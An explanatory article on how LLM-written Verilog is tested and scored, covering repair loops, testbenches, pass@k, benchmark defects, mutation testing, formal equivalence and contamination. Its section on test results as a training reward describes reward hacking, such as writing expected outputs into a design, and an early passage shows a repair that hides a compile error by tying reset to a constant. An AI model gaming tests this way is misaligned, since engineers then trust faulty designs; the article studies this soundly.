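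One reason is that a change can satisfy the compiler without satisfying the specification. Suppose a model uses `rst_n` in the decade counter but forgets to list it as an input, and the compiler reports an undeclared signal. Adding the input is the right repair. But this line also removes the error:

```verilog
wire rst_n = 1'b1;
```

The counter now compiles and appears to have a complete reset, but `rst_n` is always 1, so the reset can never trigger. The original compile error would have stopped anyone from using the module. After the bad repair, an engineer has to notice the constant or test the reset to find the fault.

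Training can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues compared models before and after training on Verilog and found fewer compilation errors but more functional failures. They conclude that such training "merely" teaches models to compile. Their own figures suggest something less bleak:

| Model before and after training | Fails before simulation | Fails in simulation | Works | Share of compiling code that works |
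|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B → CodeV-R1-Distill-7B | 63.9% → 5.2% | 24.1% → 28.5% | 11.9% → 66.3% | 33% → 70% |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B → ScaleRTL-32B | 35.7% → 3.0% | 15.3% → 22.0% | 49.0% → 75.0% | 76% → 77% |
| K2-Think-SFT | 22.3% → 11.6% | 13.1% → 16.6% | 64.5% → 71.8% | 83% → 81% |
| K2-Think | 18.8% → 10.3% | 14.0% → 16.7% | 67.1% → 73.1% | 83% → 81% |

Functional failures rose mainly because more code reached simulation. Code that compiled was about as likely to work as before training, and in the first row it was much more likely to. But training also made K2-Think-SFT fail every time on 13 problems it had usually solved before.

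Newer repair systems therefore keep correcting the code after it compiles. *CorrectHDL* (2025) starts with a loop much like RTLFixer's. It then uses a conventional tool to generate a reference design from a C or C++ program, and a second loop gives the model the differences between its design's outputs and the reference's. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) describes a loop of up to five rounds that reports compiler errors and failed tests in at most 500 characters. The loop can also compare the design's signals with a reference's, cycle by cycle, and report the first difference.

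This second kind of feedback is only as reliable as the test or reference it uses. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that tests generated from the specification may contain the same misreading as the code. If a model interprets "active-low reset" as synchronous and writes a testbench on that assumption, the wrong counter will pass. The survey recommends judging the final design with tests not used during the repair.

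## Testing the design by simulation

A simulator runs a design and shows its outputs, so it can expose a counter that compiles but counts to the wrong number. Comparing the text of the code with a known solution is a poor substitute. Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023) tried this on two tasks in *VerilogEval* using BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and the scores of working and faulty designs overlapped too much to tell the designs apart. Their benchmark therefore uses simulation to test designs, as most later ones do.

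### A testbench for the decade counter

A testbench generates inputs, feeds them to both the generated design and a trusted reference design, compares the outputs on every clock cycle, and reports any mismatch. Here is a small one for the decade counter:

```verilog
module testbench;
  reg clk = 0, rst_n = 0, en = 0;
  wire [3:0] q, q_ref;
  integer errors = 0;

  decade_counter     dut    (.clk(clk), .rst_n(rst_n), .en(en), .q(q));
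  decade_counter_ref golden (.clk(clk), .rst_n(rst_n), .en(en), .q(q_ref));

  always #5 clk = ~clk;

  initial begin
    #12 rst_n = 1; en = 1;
    #100 $display("%0d mismatches", errors);
    $finish;
  end

  always @(negedge clk)
    if (q !== q_ref) begin
      errors = errors + 1;
      $display("time %0t: got %0d, expected %0d", $time, q, q_ref);
    end
endmodule
```

The lines that begin with `decade_counter` create one copy of the generated counter, called `dut` for "device under test", and one of the reference. Both receive the same inputs. `#5` is a delay of five time units, so the clock rises at times 5, 15, 25 and so on.

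The `initial` block runs once. It keeps the reset at 0 until time 12, after the first rising edge, so both counters start from 0. It then sets the reset and the enable to 1, waits 100 time units, long enough for ten more rising edges, and prints the number of mismatches.

The last block compares the outputs on each falling edge, when both have settled. It uses `!==` because any comparison with X (unknown) using `!=` gives X. An `if` treats X as false, so a counter whose output stayed X would pass.

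Suppose the generated design is the counter that tests `q > 4'd9`. After nine rising edges with the enable on, both counters show 9. On the tenth, the reference returns to 0, the faulty counter goes to 10, and the testbench prints `time 110: got 10, expected 0`. With `#90` instead of `#100`, the simulation would end one edge earlier and report no mismatches.

Even with ten edges, this testbench cannot distinguish a synchronous reset from an asynchronous one, because it holds the reset low through a rising edge, where both kinds clear the counter. Pulling the reset low again later does not help if the reset falls just before a rising edge and the testbench compares the outputs just after that edge, since both counters then show 0. To reveal the difference, the reset has to fall just after a rising edge, and the testbench has to compare the outputs before the next one. If the count is 5 when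 the reset falls, the asynchronous counter drops to 0 and the synchronous one still shows 5.

### Random inputs and rare faults

An engineer can write a test by hand only for a fault they have already thought of. Liu and colleagues therefore combined hand-written inputs with random ones. The random inputs last from a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones. Random inputs can find faults that nobody anticipated, but they are bad at finding rare ones.

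Suppose an 8-bit multiplier gives a wrong answer for exactly one pair of inputs. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible pairs, so the chance that 1,000 random tests find the fault is

1 − (65,535/65,536)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5%

About 45,000 random tests would give an even chance of finding it. For a circuit this small, it makes more sense to try all 65,536 input pairs. Trying every pair for a 32-bit multiplier would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

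Clocked circuits are harder still to test, because a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. The faulty counter reaches 10 only after ten enabled edges with no reset among them. Suppose a testbench sets the enable and the reset to 0 or 1 at random on every cycle. The count then goes up with probability 1/4, clears with probability 1/2, and otherwise stays the same. An increase is half as likely as a reset, so the chance of ten increases before the next reset is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. A thousand random cycles would expose the fault less than 1% of the time. If the testbench instead keeps the reset off and randomizes only the enable, about 20 cycles are usually enough.

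### Scoring one attempt or several

A model can give a different answer each time, so researchers often collect several answers to the same problem. The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* answers passes.

Suppose a model writes *n* designs and *c* of them pass. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the *n* designs, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. The chance that a random choice contains at least one working design is therefore

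pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark score is the average of this number over all the problems.

If three of ten designs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five designs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The simpler formula, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.832 and underestimates pass@5 on average. Liu and colleagues, who used *n* = 20, warn that *n* has to be fairly large for a stable estimate.

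With a pass@5 of 0.917, five designs will very probably include a working one, but a design picked from them at random works only 30% of the time. The benchmark identifies the working design with its own testbench, but an engineer with a new circuit may not have a testbench. Pinckney, Batten and colleagues (2024) reported only pass@1 in *Revisiting VerilogEval* because a model in normal use gets one attempt per request. They considered scores for larger *k* mainly useful for showing developers whether a model has the necessary knowledge at all.

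The difference can be large. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, tested nine models on two benchmarks. On the revised VerilogEval, the models averaged 54.0% with one answer and 71.3% with ten. On ResBench, the averages were 53.2% and 77.8%. (Choosing well among the ten answers without the benchmark's testbench is a separate problem.)

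*VerilogMonkey* (Niu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gave six models up to 512 attempts at each problem. On VerilogEval, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 75.0% to 94.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 64.1% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. On RTLLM, it rose from 70% to 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 60% to 82% for GPT-4o. Hundreds of attempts at one problem cost between $0.04 and $10, far less than an engineer's time.

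Most of the gain came from the early attempts, and problems of medium length benefited most. When the reference code was longer than about 1,000 tokens, hundreds of attempts helped little, and Niu and colleagues conclude that a model's underlying ability sets the limit. A reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.3% on VerilogEval with ten attempts, so longer reasoning on each attempt achieved nearly as much as hundreds of quick attempts.

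In this experiment, too, an attempt counts as successful if it passes the benchmark's tests. More attempts also mean more chances for a faulty design to pass. If a testbench wrongly passes 1% of faulty designs, and the model produces 512 faulty designs with independent faults, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will pass.

### The main benchmarks

VerilogEval takes its 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog through exercises. Liu and colleagues converted the site's diagrams and waveforms into text by hand and left out exercises in which one module has to contain another. Solutions to such exercises are easy to find online, so models may have seen them in training.

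The 2024 revision, VerilogEval v2, keeps the 156 problems. In the original, the model continues from a module header. The revision adds a version of each problem phrased as a question, with no code to continue from. Pinckney and colleagues also corrected the description or testbench of 14 problems and added a program that sorts failures by type, such as an asynchronous reset that should be synchronous.

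Their experiments show how much a score can depend on the prompt. One problem was to write eight flip-flops that respond to the rising clock edge. Llama 3 70B solved it in all 20 attempts. With one worked example added to the prompt, it succeeded only once in 20, and with three examples it never did, because it kept leaving out the closing `endmodule`. This appears to be the same problem that all 17 models failed in the 2026 study by Liu, Yang and colleagues. Since Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, had solved it every time without examples, the 17 models' failures probably came from the test setup.

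Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) created *RTLLM* to include larger designs than earlier researchers had used. They set three goals: correct syntax, correct function, and good quality, which covers speed, power and area. The collection has since grown from 30 designs to 50, including dividers, memory queues and a traffic-light controller. RTLLM's testbenches contain the expected behavior themselves, whereas VerilogEval's simulate a reference design alongside the generated one.

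*ResBench* (Guo and Zhao, 2025) collects 56 FPGA design problems in 12 categories, from simple logic to encryption and financial calculations. A testbench checks each design against fixed test cases, and a synthesis tool then measures how much of the chip the working designs use. In one problem, the circuit must compute (*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)². Qwen2.5 implemented the expression as written, which took 213 of the FPGA's small logic tables. GPT-4 simplified it to 4*ab*, which needed only one of the chip's built-in multipliers.

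Guo and Zhao avoided pass@k because they wanted to separate designs that fail synthesis from designs that synthesize but do the wrong thing. In the pipelining category, where a circuit spreads its work over several clock cycles, nine models wrote 675 designs. Of these, 117 worked, 383 synthesized but gave wrong results, and 175 failed synthesis.

NVIDIA's *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP) is a much larger benchmark (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025). About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems for it, and the team kept 783 after checking them. The 13 categories include writing new designs, changing existing ones, fixing bugs, writing testbenches and answering questions about code. Most of the tests are Python scripts that drive a simulator, and the model is given neither the scripts nor the reference solution. To check the tests, the team required the reference solution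 to pass and the unfinished starting code to fail.

CVDP scores often cover different parts of the benchmark. Eryilmaz, for example, used only the 302 code-writing problems that need neither an agent nor a commercial simulator. The benchmark has also changed. Si2, a chip-design industry group, reports in *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* that a new version aimed at AI agents came out on June 8, 2026. Si2's *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* presents a public ranking based on CVDP that lets anyone inspect how a model got its score, which should make comparisons easier.

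### How current models score

The table below gives single-attempt scores from several sources. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes an agent for writing Verilog and also gives the model's score without the agent. *RTL-Interact* (2026) presents models trained to use design tools such as simulators. *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects published results, covers the CVDP category in which a model writes a design from a description.

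| Benchmark | Model | pass@1 | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | GPT-5 | 85.9% | August 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| VerilogEval v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | August 2026 | *VeriTrace* |
| RTLLM 2.0 | RTL-Interact-32B | 77.2% | October 2026 | *RTL-Interact* |
| ResBench | GPT-5 | 73.2% | August 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
| CVDP | RTL-Interact-32B with tools | 48.7% | October 2026 | *RTL-Interact* |
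| CVDP, description to code | GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | May 2026 | Wizwand |
| CVDP, description to code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8% | May 2026 | Wizwand |
| CVDP, description to code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.0% | June 2025 | Pinckney and colleagues |

On the original VerilogEval-Human problems, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 90.8% that Liu, Yang and colleagues measured.

In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 scored far above 50% on both benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 scored at least 64% on both. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which says that even the most capable models reach only 30–50% on Verilog benchmarks. That range roughly fits the six small open models in the study, which scored between 31% and 56%. Published scores also lag behind current models, since GPT-5 was already a year old in August 2026.

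Agents score higher than models alone, but their results measure something different. In *VeriTrace*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.4% alone and 100% inside the agent. An earlier agent, VerilogCoder, reached 94%, but Pinckney and colleagues point out that it had access to the testbench and could keep debugging until its design passed.

Strong models now have little room to improve on VerilogEval. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 146 of the 156 problems in at least one of five attempts. The researchers considered seven of the ten remaining problems defective. A difference of two or three points between strong models may therefore reflect the benchmark's defects more than the models' ability.

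The CVDP scores are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 scored lower in 2026 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 2025. It is very hard to believe that GPT-5.5 is worse at these problems, so the prompts, the benchmark version or the selection of problems probably differed. GPT-5.5 also gained less than five points from having five attempts instead of one, so it failed about half of the problems every time. Some may be too hard for it. But a strong model would also fail repeatedly if a hidden test checked a requirement that the description left out, and Pinckney and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the benchmark may limit the highest possible score.

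### How much of the design a test exercises

Engineers usually judge a testbench by its coverage, the share of the design that it exercises. Line coverage counts the lines of code that ran. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each `if` or `case` that occurred, and condition coverage does the same for the separate parts of a compound condition. Toggle coverage counts the signals that changed both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

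For the decade counter, coverage shows that the test with nine edges is incomplete, because the line that returns the count to 0 after 9 never runs. But coverage can miss a mistake in the reset. An improved test might run for ten edges, switch the enable off for a while, and pull the reset low just before a rising edge. Every line and branch would run and every signal would change both ways, so coverage would be 100%, yet a counter with a synchronous reset would still pass.

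Coverage shows which parts of the circuit a test reached, but the test catches a fault there only if the fault produces a wrong output and the testbench checks that output. In *NotSoTiny* (2025), only about 26% of the testbenches supplied with a set of open-source chip designs contained more than one assertion and reached 80% coverage.

*DVBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write testbenches, illustrates the difference between coverage and fault detection. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a testbench with 100% line, condition, branch and toggle coverage that caught only 80% of the faults planted in the design. On another, its testbench had between 92% and 98% coverage but caught every planted fault.

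Coverage is still useful as feedback. In *AutoVeriFix* (2025), a language model writes tests and then improves them based on which parts of the design they missed. With GPT-4 on RTLLM, this lowered the rate of false passes from 28.4% to 7.6%.

### Testing the tests

Planting faults on purpose measures a testbench more directly. An engineer makes many copies of a correct design, each with one small fault, and counts how many of these copies (called mutants) fail the test. Here is how three tests would do on five mutants of the decade counter:

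| Change to the correct counter | Nine edges | Ten edges | Ten edges and a reset between clock edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| `q + 4'd1` becomes `q - 4'd1` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `if (en)` becomes `if (!en)` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `if (!rst_n)` becomes `if (rst_n)` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `q == 4'd9` becomes `q > 4'd9` | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `or negedge rst_n` deleted | Missed | Missed | Caught |
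| Share caught | 60% | 80% | 100% |

*GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied this method to RTLLM 2.0 and found that many of its testbenches are weak. Of the 50 designs, 46 were suitable for the experiment. Their testbenches caught a median of 74% of the mutants, and 33 fell below Bhadra's standard of 95%. Three caught none. One of these, the testbench for an 8-bit adder, passed a version with every bit of the sum inverted, although this was the only mutant Bhadra tried on it.

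The larger designs had the weakest tests. In the third of designs with the most mutants, the median testbench caught 61% of them, compared with 100% in the third with the fewest. Models also make more mistakes on larger designs, so RTLLM scores probably overstate how often models write correct code. It is unclear by how much, because models' faults may be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones.

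Bhadra could not test CVDP in the same way, because mutants require a correct design to start from. NVIDIA leaves the reference solutions out of the public release so that models cannot learn them. This also prevents outsiders from checking how good the benchmark's tests are.

### When a correct design fails

Tests can also reject designs that work. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) audited VerilogEval, RTLLM and a newer benchmark, ChipBench, and found 26 problems with defects that affect whether a design passes. In some the testbench is wrong, and in others the description is ambiguous but the testbench accepts only one reading.

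Even the cause of a defect can be hard to settle. In RTLLM, the reference design for a divider fails the benchmark's own testbench. For 123 divided by 123, it outputs 6400 in hexadecimal, where the testbench expects 1. *TuRTLe* and Bhadra both attribute the failure to the reference design, but the audit of the three benchmarks lists the testbench as faulty. Either way, the test result is very weak evidence of whether a generated divider is correct.

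Other false failures come from how simulators handle time. Bhadra found a clock generator in RTLLM whose testbench reads the clock at the same instant the design changes it. Because of this race condition, the reference design fails 20 checks, but it might pass all of them in another simulator. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) describes six supposedly faulty designs that were equivalent to their references and failed only because of details such as an explicit delay in the code or a starting value in the reference that no real circuit would have.

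Test results can also depend on the simulator's version and settings. According to *iCoder-27B* (2026), the official test setups require Icarus Verilog 11 for one benchmark, 12 for VerilogEval and RTLLM, and 13 for CVDP, because the versions support different parts of SystemVerilog. Bhadra at first rejected two valid RTLLM designs because a setting limited the simulator to the 2001 version of Verilog.

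The maximum length allowed for an answer can affect a model's ranking. In Bhadra's own benchmark, three of seven models often reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing their code. After Bhadra raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, one model went from fifth place to first. A few other conditions also changed between the two runs, but a model cannot pass if its code is cut off.

Language models also make mistakes in the testbenches they write. In one case from *VHDLSuite*, a model wrote both a design and its test, and the design failed because the model had miscalculated one of the expected values. Finding the error took three rounds of revision, and in the second the model only reworded some comments about timing. Once the model corrected the expected value, the unchanged design passed all 132 checks.

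### Test results as a training reward

Because a simulator can check designs automatically, researchers can also use it to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several designs for a task, a testbench checks them, and the training makes the model more likely to write designs like those that passed. The Verilog models CodeV-R1 and VeriPrefer were trained with rewards based on testbench results. When Yang and colleagues tested them on VerilogEval v2, CodeV-R1 solved 56.4% of the problems on one attempt and VeriPrefer solved 41.7%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on which CodeV-R1 is based, solved 33.3%.

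That comparison also includes the effect of CodeV-R1's other training. *RTL-Interact* provides better evidence, because it compares models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on CVDP by 5.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 6.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

If a model is rewarded only when its design passes, it learns nothing about a task on which all its attempts fail. A design with sound logic and one missing semicolon gets zero, the same as nonsense. *VERIRL* (2025) therefore calls feedback from simulation "sparse and brittle". It trains a second model to score designs, using pairs in which one design had a higher pass rate than the other. It also retries failed attempts from intermediate steps, so that nearly correct designs are not wasted.

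The training also rewards bugs that the tests miss. If a testbench stops after nine edges, the counter that reaches 10 gets the full reward, and so does a counter that never checks for 9. The second is shorter and easier to write, so training could well make a model more likely to produce it.

A model might also learn to pass the tests without solving the task. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reviews research on this in ordinary software, where models have used tricks such as writing the expected test answers into the program. A model writing Verilog could do the same with a table of expected outputs, particularly if the tests always use the same inputs. The documented cases seem to come from software, so this is a plausible but not an established problem for hardware. Fresh random inputs and tests that the model never sees would make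 such cheating harder.

People can also end up working towards the measure instead of the goal. Bhadra wanted every testbench in the GateTruth benchmark to catch at least 95% of the planted faults, and reported that all 60 did. That result depended partly on excluding mutants that supposedly behaved just like the correct design. When Bhadra later ran the tests on 72 of these mutants, the tests caught 36, which proved that those 36 were real faults. After this correction and stricter counting, only 46 of the 60 testbenches met the standard. Bhadra had revised ten testbenches specifically to meet it, and seven of those still fell short.

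## Comparing designs by formal proof

Formal equivalence checking compares two designs over every allowed input sequence, while a testbench checks only the sequences it runs. The result is either a proof that the designs always give the same outputs or a counterexample, which is an input sequence for which the outputs differ. In a benchmark, the two designs are the model's and the reference.

### How an equivalence check works

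The tool feeds both designs the same inputs and combines their outputs into one signal that is 1 whenever they differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. Here is one for two versions of an AND gate:

```verilog
module miter (input a, b, output diff);
  wire y_ref = a & b;
  wire y_gen = ~(~a | ~b);
  assign diff = y_ref ^ y_gen;
endmodule
```

The symbol `~` means "not", and `^` means exclusive or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Designs with several output bits need one exclusive or per bit, and an OR gate combines the results.

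A program called a SAT solver then looks for values of `a` and `b` that make `diff` 1. It picks a value for one signal and works out what follows for the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it rules out every combination that would fail for the same reason, so it doesn't have to try each one. In this example no values make `diff` 1, so the two versions are equivalent. If the generated version were `a + b`, as in HAVEN's waveform example, the solver would return a counterexample such as `a` = 1 and `b` = 0.

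On some circuits, a formal equivalence check takes seconds where exhaustive simulation would take centuries, but this speed is not guaranteed. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, describe equivalence checking as computationally intractable, and multipliers are notoriously hard to check. A check can therefore run out of time and give no answer.

### One clock step, several, or all of them

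Registers complicate the comparison because they make the output depend on earlier inputs. The simplest solution is to check a single clock step. The tool treats each register's current contents as an extra input and its next contents as an extra output, which leaves a combinational circuit.

*MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026) uses formal proof to compare redesigns of a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The circuits are designed for Tiny Tapeout, an educational project that manufactures many people's small chip designs together. The free tool Yosys proved that each redesign matched the original for every possible register value, except at one address of the chip's debugging interface, which the proof excluded. Simulating all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) input combinations also showed that the arithmetic matched.

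The proof relied on the registers having the same names in both designs, as they normally do when an engineer compares a design before and after synthesis. A language model may use other names, or store the same information in a different number of registers, and then the tool has no obvious way to match the registers.

Even when the registers match, a one-step check can reject a correct design. Suppose the reference for the decade counter tests `q == 4'd9` and a model writes `q >= 4'd9`. With the enable at 1 and the reset off, the two behave like this:

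| Current count | Next count with `q == 4'd9` | Next count with `q >= 4'd9` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | One higher | One higher |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 14 | One higher | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

Both counters meet the specification. They differ only from 10 to 14, and after a reset neither ever gets there. But a one-step check considers every register value, reachable or not, so it reports a difference at 10. (An engineer might even prefer the second version, because it recovers at once if electrical interference flips a bit.)

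A bounded check avoids this false alarm by starting from reset. The tool makes one copy of the miter for each clock cycle, up to some number *k*, and uses the next register values from each copy as the current values in the following one. The solver then searches for inputs that make the outputs differ within *k* cycles. It finds none for the two correct counters, however large *k* is.

The faulty counter that tests `q > 4'd9` does not show a wrong value until the tenth enabled clock edge. A formal check of nine edges passes it, as does a testbench that stops too early. A formal check of ten edges covers all 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of the enable and reset, so it is certain to catch the fault, while random simulation could miss it.

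But the formula grows with every cycle, and some faults appear very late. A timer that counts one second on a 100 MHz clock expires only after 100 million cycles.

A full sequential proof covers any number of cycles. One method is induction, which for the two correct counters has two steps:

1. After a reset, both counters hold 0.
2. If both hold the same number from 0 to 9, they again hold the same number from 0 to 9 after the next clock edge, whatever the inputs.

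Together, these steps prove that the counters never differ. Without the words "from 0 to 9", step 2 would also have to cover two counters that both hold 10, and it would fail.

Assuming a longer period of agreement doesn't help here. With the enable at 0, both counters could stay at 10 for thirty cycles and then differ on the first enabled edge. The tool has to work out either that the count never exceeds 9 or which states are reachable. Finding the reachable states is easy when there are ten, but a design with 100 register bits could have up to 2¹⁰⁰.

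| Check | What a pass guarantees | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clock step | Same outputs and next values from every state | Needs matching registers and can report differences that never occur | Usually lowest |
| Bounded, *k* cycles | No difference within *k* cycles of reset | Misses later differences | Grows with *k* |
| Full sequential | No difference at any time after reset | May never finish | Usually highest |

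If two designs pass the one-step check and start in the same state, their states match on every later cycle, because the check shows that equal states lead to equal states. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which compares 72 pairs of circuits from encryption, image and network designs, rightly notes that its one-step comparisons are not themselves proofs over arbitrarily many cycles. The matching start has to be established separately.

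### When the specification allows several circuits

A sequential check accepts both counters because they give the same outputs on every cycle. But if a specification leaves a multiplier's latency open, one design may deliver its result after two cycles and another after three. Both are correct, but a cycle-by-cycle comparison reports a difference.

Don't-care outputs cause the same problem. Suppose a circuit has a data output and a signal called `valid`, and the specification gives the data a meaning only while `valid` is 1. One design may output 0 the rest of the time and another may keep its last result. The miter then needs a condition:

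```verilog
assign diff = (valid_ref ^ valid_gen)
            | (valid_ref & (data_ref != data_gen));
```

This still requires both designs to raise `valid` at the same time, so it doesn't solve the latency problem. To solve it, the comparison has to store results and match them in order.

Someone has to write these conditions, and one that excludes too many cases hides real errors. If the set-up for the decade counter assumed that the enable is always 1, a counter with no enable logic would pass. *EquivSVA* (2026), which describes a dataset of equivalent designs, therefore guarantees equivalence only under the assumptions of the test set-up.

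Another solution is to close the gaps in the specification. For *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had software agents and then people revise each module description until it fitted only one reference design, including its reset conditions. They simulated designs that came with a hand-written testbench and formally compared the rest. On tasks that asked for a module from a description, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 54.6% and Llama 3.3 19.7%. The revised descriptions make the scoring fairer, but these tasks no longer measure how a model handles a gap in a specification, a common source of mismatches in practice.

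Equivalence checking also allows tests without a human-written specification. In what the researchers call a round trip, a model describes an existing design in words, without any code, and then rebuilds it from that description. An equivalence checker compares the result with the original. On VerilogEval's problems, GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% with the benchmark's descriptions and 64.1% with its own. CodeV-R1 fell from 68.8% to 0.2%. A failure can come from a bad description or from bad code, and CodeV-R1's drop probably reflects its narrow training in writing Verilog.

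### NotSoTiny

*NotSoTiny* applies equivalence checking to designs submitted to Tiny Tapeout for manufacture. It started with 1,572 projects and kept the 1,021 that were complete and could each be merged into a single file. Removing one module at a time from these projects gave 5,309 tasks. The model sees the rest of the project and has to write the missing module without a separate specification, so it must infer the module's function from the surrounding code.

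Removing near-duplicates left 3,062 tasks. Finally, the team checked each reference module for equivalence with itself, and only 1,114 tasks passed. The automatic script could not prove the other 64% of modules equal to an identical copy. The benchmark therefore favors designs that are easy to check, although its modules are still much larger than those in older benchmarks. They average 118 lines of code, compared with 17 for VerilogEval and 38 for RTLLM.

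The check uses Yosys and a miter, a circuit that gives two designs the same inputs and compares their outputs. The miter's output signal is reversed, so 1 means "equal". Yosys runs a one-step check first, then induction over up to 30 cycles. The table shows the results for some of the 11 open-weight models in the December 2025 test.

| Model | Compiles | Proved equivalent | Logic matched |
|---|---|---|---|
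| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 86.8% | 23.4% | 66.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.0% | 20.9% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | 14.7% | 43.0% |
| HAVEN, 7 billion parameters | 33.4% | 4.2% | 16.6% |

The last column is a partial-credit score. Yosys divides each design into sections of logic, and the score is the share of sections that match the reference.

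In a comparison of three models, 95–97% of the code that compiled also passed the projects' own testbenches, far more than formal proof found equivalent. Those testbenches were poor, with a median of one assertion each and 67% coverage, so most of the gap is probably due to real differences that they missed.

Some of the failures may still be unfair. The surrounding code might never use some of a module's inputs, in which case the model has no information about what the original did with them. Induction over 30 cycles, as *NotSoTiny* describes it, would also probably fail to prove the two correct decade counters equal, because both could stay at 10 with the enable off.

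The check can also be too lenient. The team warns that it may miss bugs that appear only after long sequences, and that it may treat different reset styles as equivalent if the designs soon behave alike. A design could therefore pass with a synchronous reset in place of an asynchronous one.

The scores are weak evidence about the best current models, since the test included no proprietary models and all 11 models tested are now at least a year old. *NotSoTiny 26 07*, the July 2026 release, has 1,146 tasks from newer Tiny Tapeout designs, and the team publishes model results on a separate leaderboard.

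### Leaked benchmarks

The team plans to replace the tasks every six months because benchmark solutions can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Formal proof can't detect this, since a memorized solution is also equivalent to the reference.

In *VeriContaminated*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in VerilogEval and RTLLM. They found that the training sets for two Verilog models, RTLCoder and VeriGen, contain designs very similar in structure to the benchmarks' solutions. For models whose training data is secret, one indirect method collects 50 answers to the same problem and treats the problem as contaminated if the answers are nearly identical. By this measure, 100% of the problems in both benchmarks were contaminated for GPT-4o, and at least 98.7% for GPT-3.5.

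Those rates are hard to take literally. GPT-4o solved only 44% of the RTLLM problems and 60% of the VerilogEval ones, but a model that had memorized all the answers should have solved more. DeepSeek-Coder solved almost as many RTLLM problems, 42%, with a contamination rate of 58%. A model may also repeat itself because a problem is easy or because it always makes the same mistake.

The other method, which *NotSoTiny* also uses, is called Min-K. It measures how surprising a model finds the least predictable parts of a reference solution:

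Min-K = (1/|*S*|) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*), summed over the tokens *xᵢ* in *S*

Here *S* is the *K*% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, given the text before them. Code absent from a model's training data usually contains a few very unlikely tokens, which lower the score. Across 11 models from late 2024, RTLLM's solutions scored consistently higher than *NotSoTiny*'s.

This is consistent with leakage, but RTLLM also consists largely of textbook circuits, and a model can predict the code for a standard adder without having seen that particular version. The comparison left out VerilogEval because its modules are too short. There is good evidence that benchmark solutions reached some training sets, but nobody has established how many points this adds to a model's score.

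### Assertions and empty proofs

A new circuit usually has no reference design. Engineers can instead write assertions, formally stated properties that the design must satisfy, and have a tool try to prove them. For the decade counter, one could be:

```verilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!rst_n)
  (en && q == 4'd9) |=> (q == 4'd0));
```

The part before the arrow `|=>` is the trigger. Whenever the enable is 1 and the count is 9 at a rising clock edge, the count must be 0 at the next edge, unless a reset intervenes. The counter that continues to 10 fails, and the tool produces the sequence of inputs that causes the failure.

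But the counter with a 3-bit register, which returns to 0 after 7, passes. Its count never reaches 9, so the assertion is never triggered and cannot fail. Engineers call such a pass vacuous. Qayyum, Ain and colleagues list two other causes in *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA*. The engineer's assumptions about the inputs may rule out the case the assertion is meant to check, or part of the assertion may have no effect on the result. For example, requiring a 4-bit count to be "0 or at most 15" allows every possible value.

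A common safeguard is to have the tool find at least one run in which the trigger occurs. Even then, an assertion may check very little. For example, a counter that alternates between 0 and 9 satisfies the assertion above, and the trigger occurs every other cycle.

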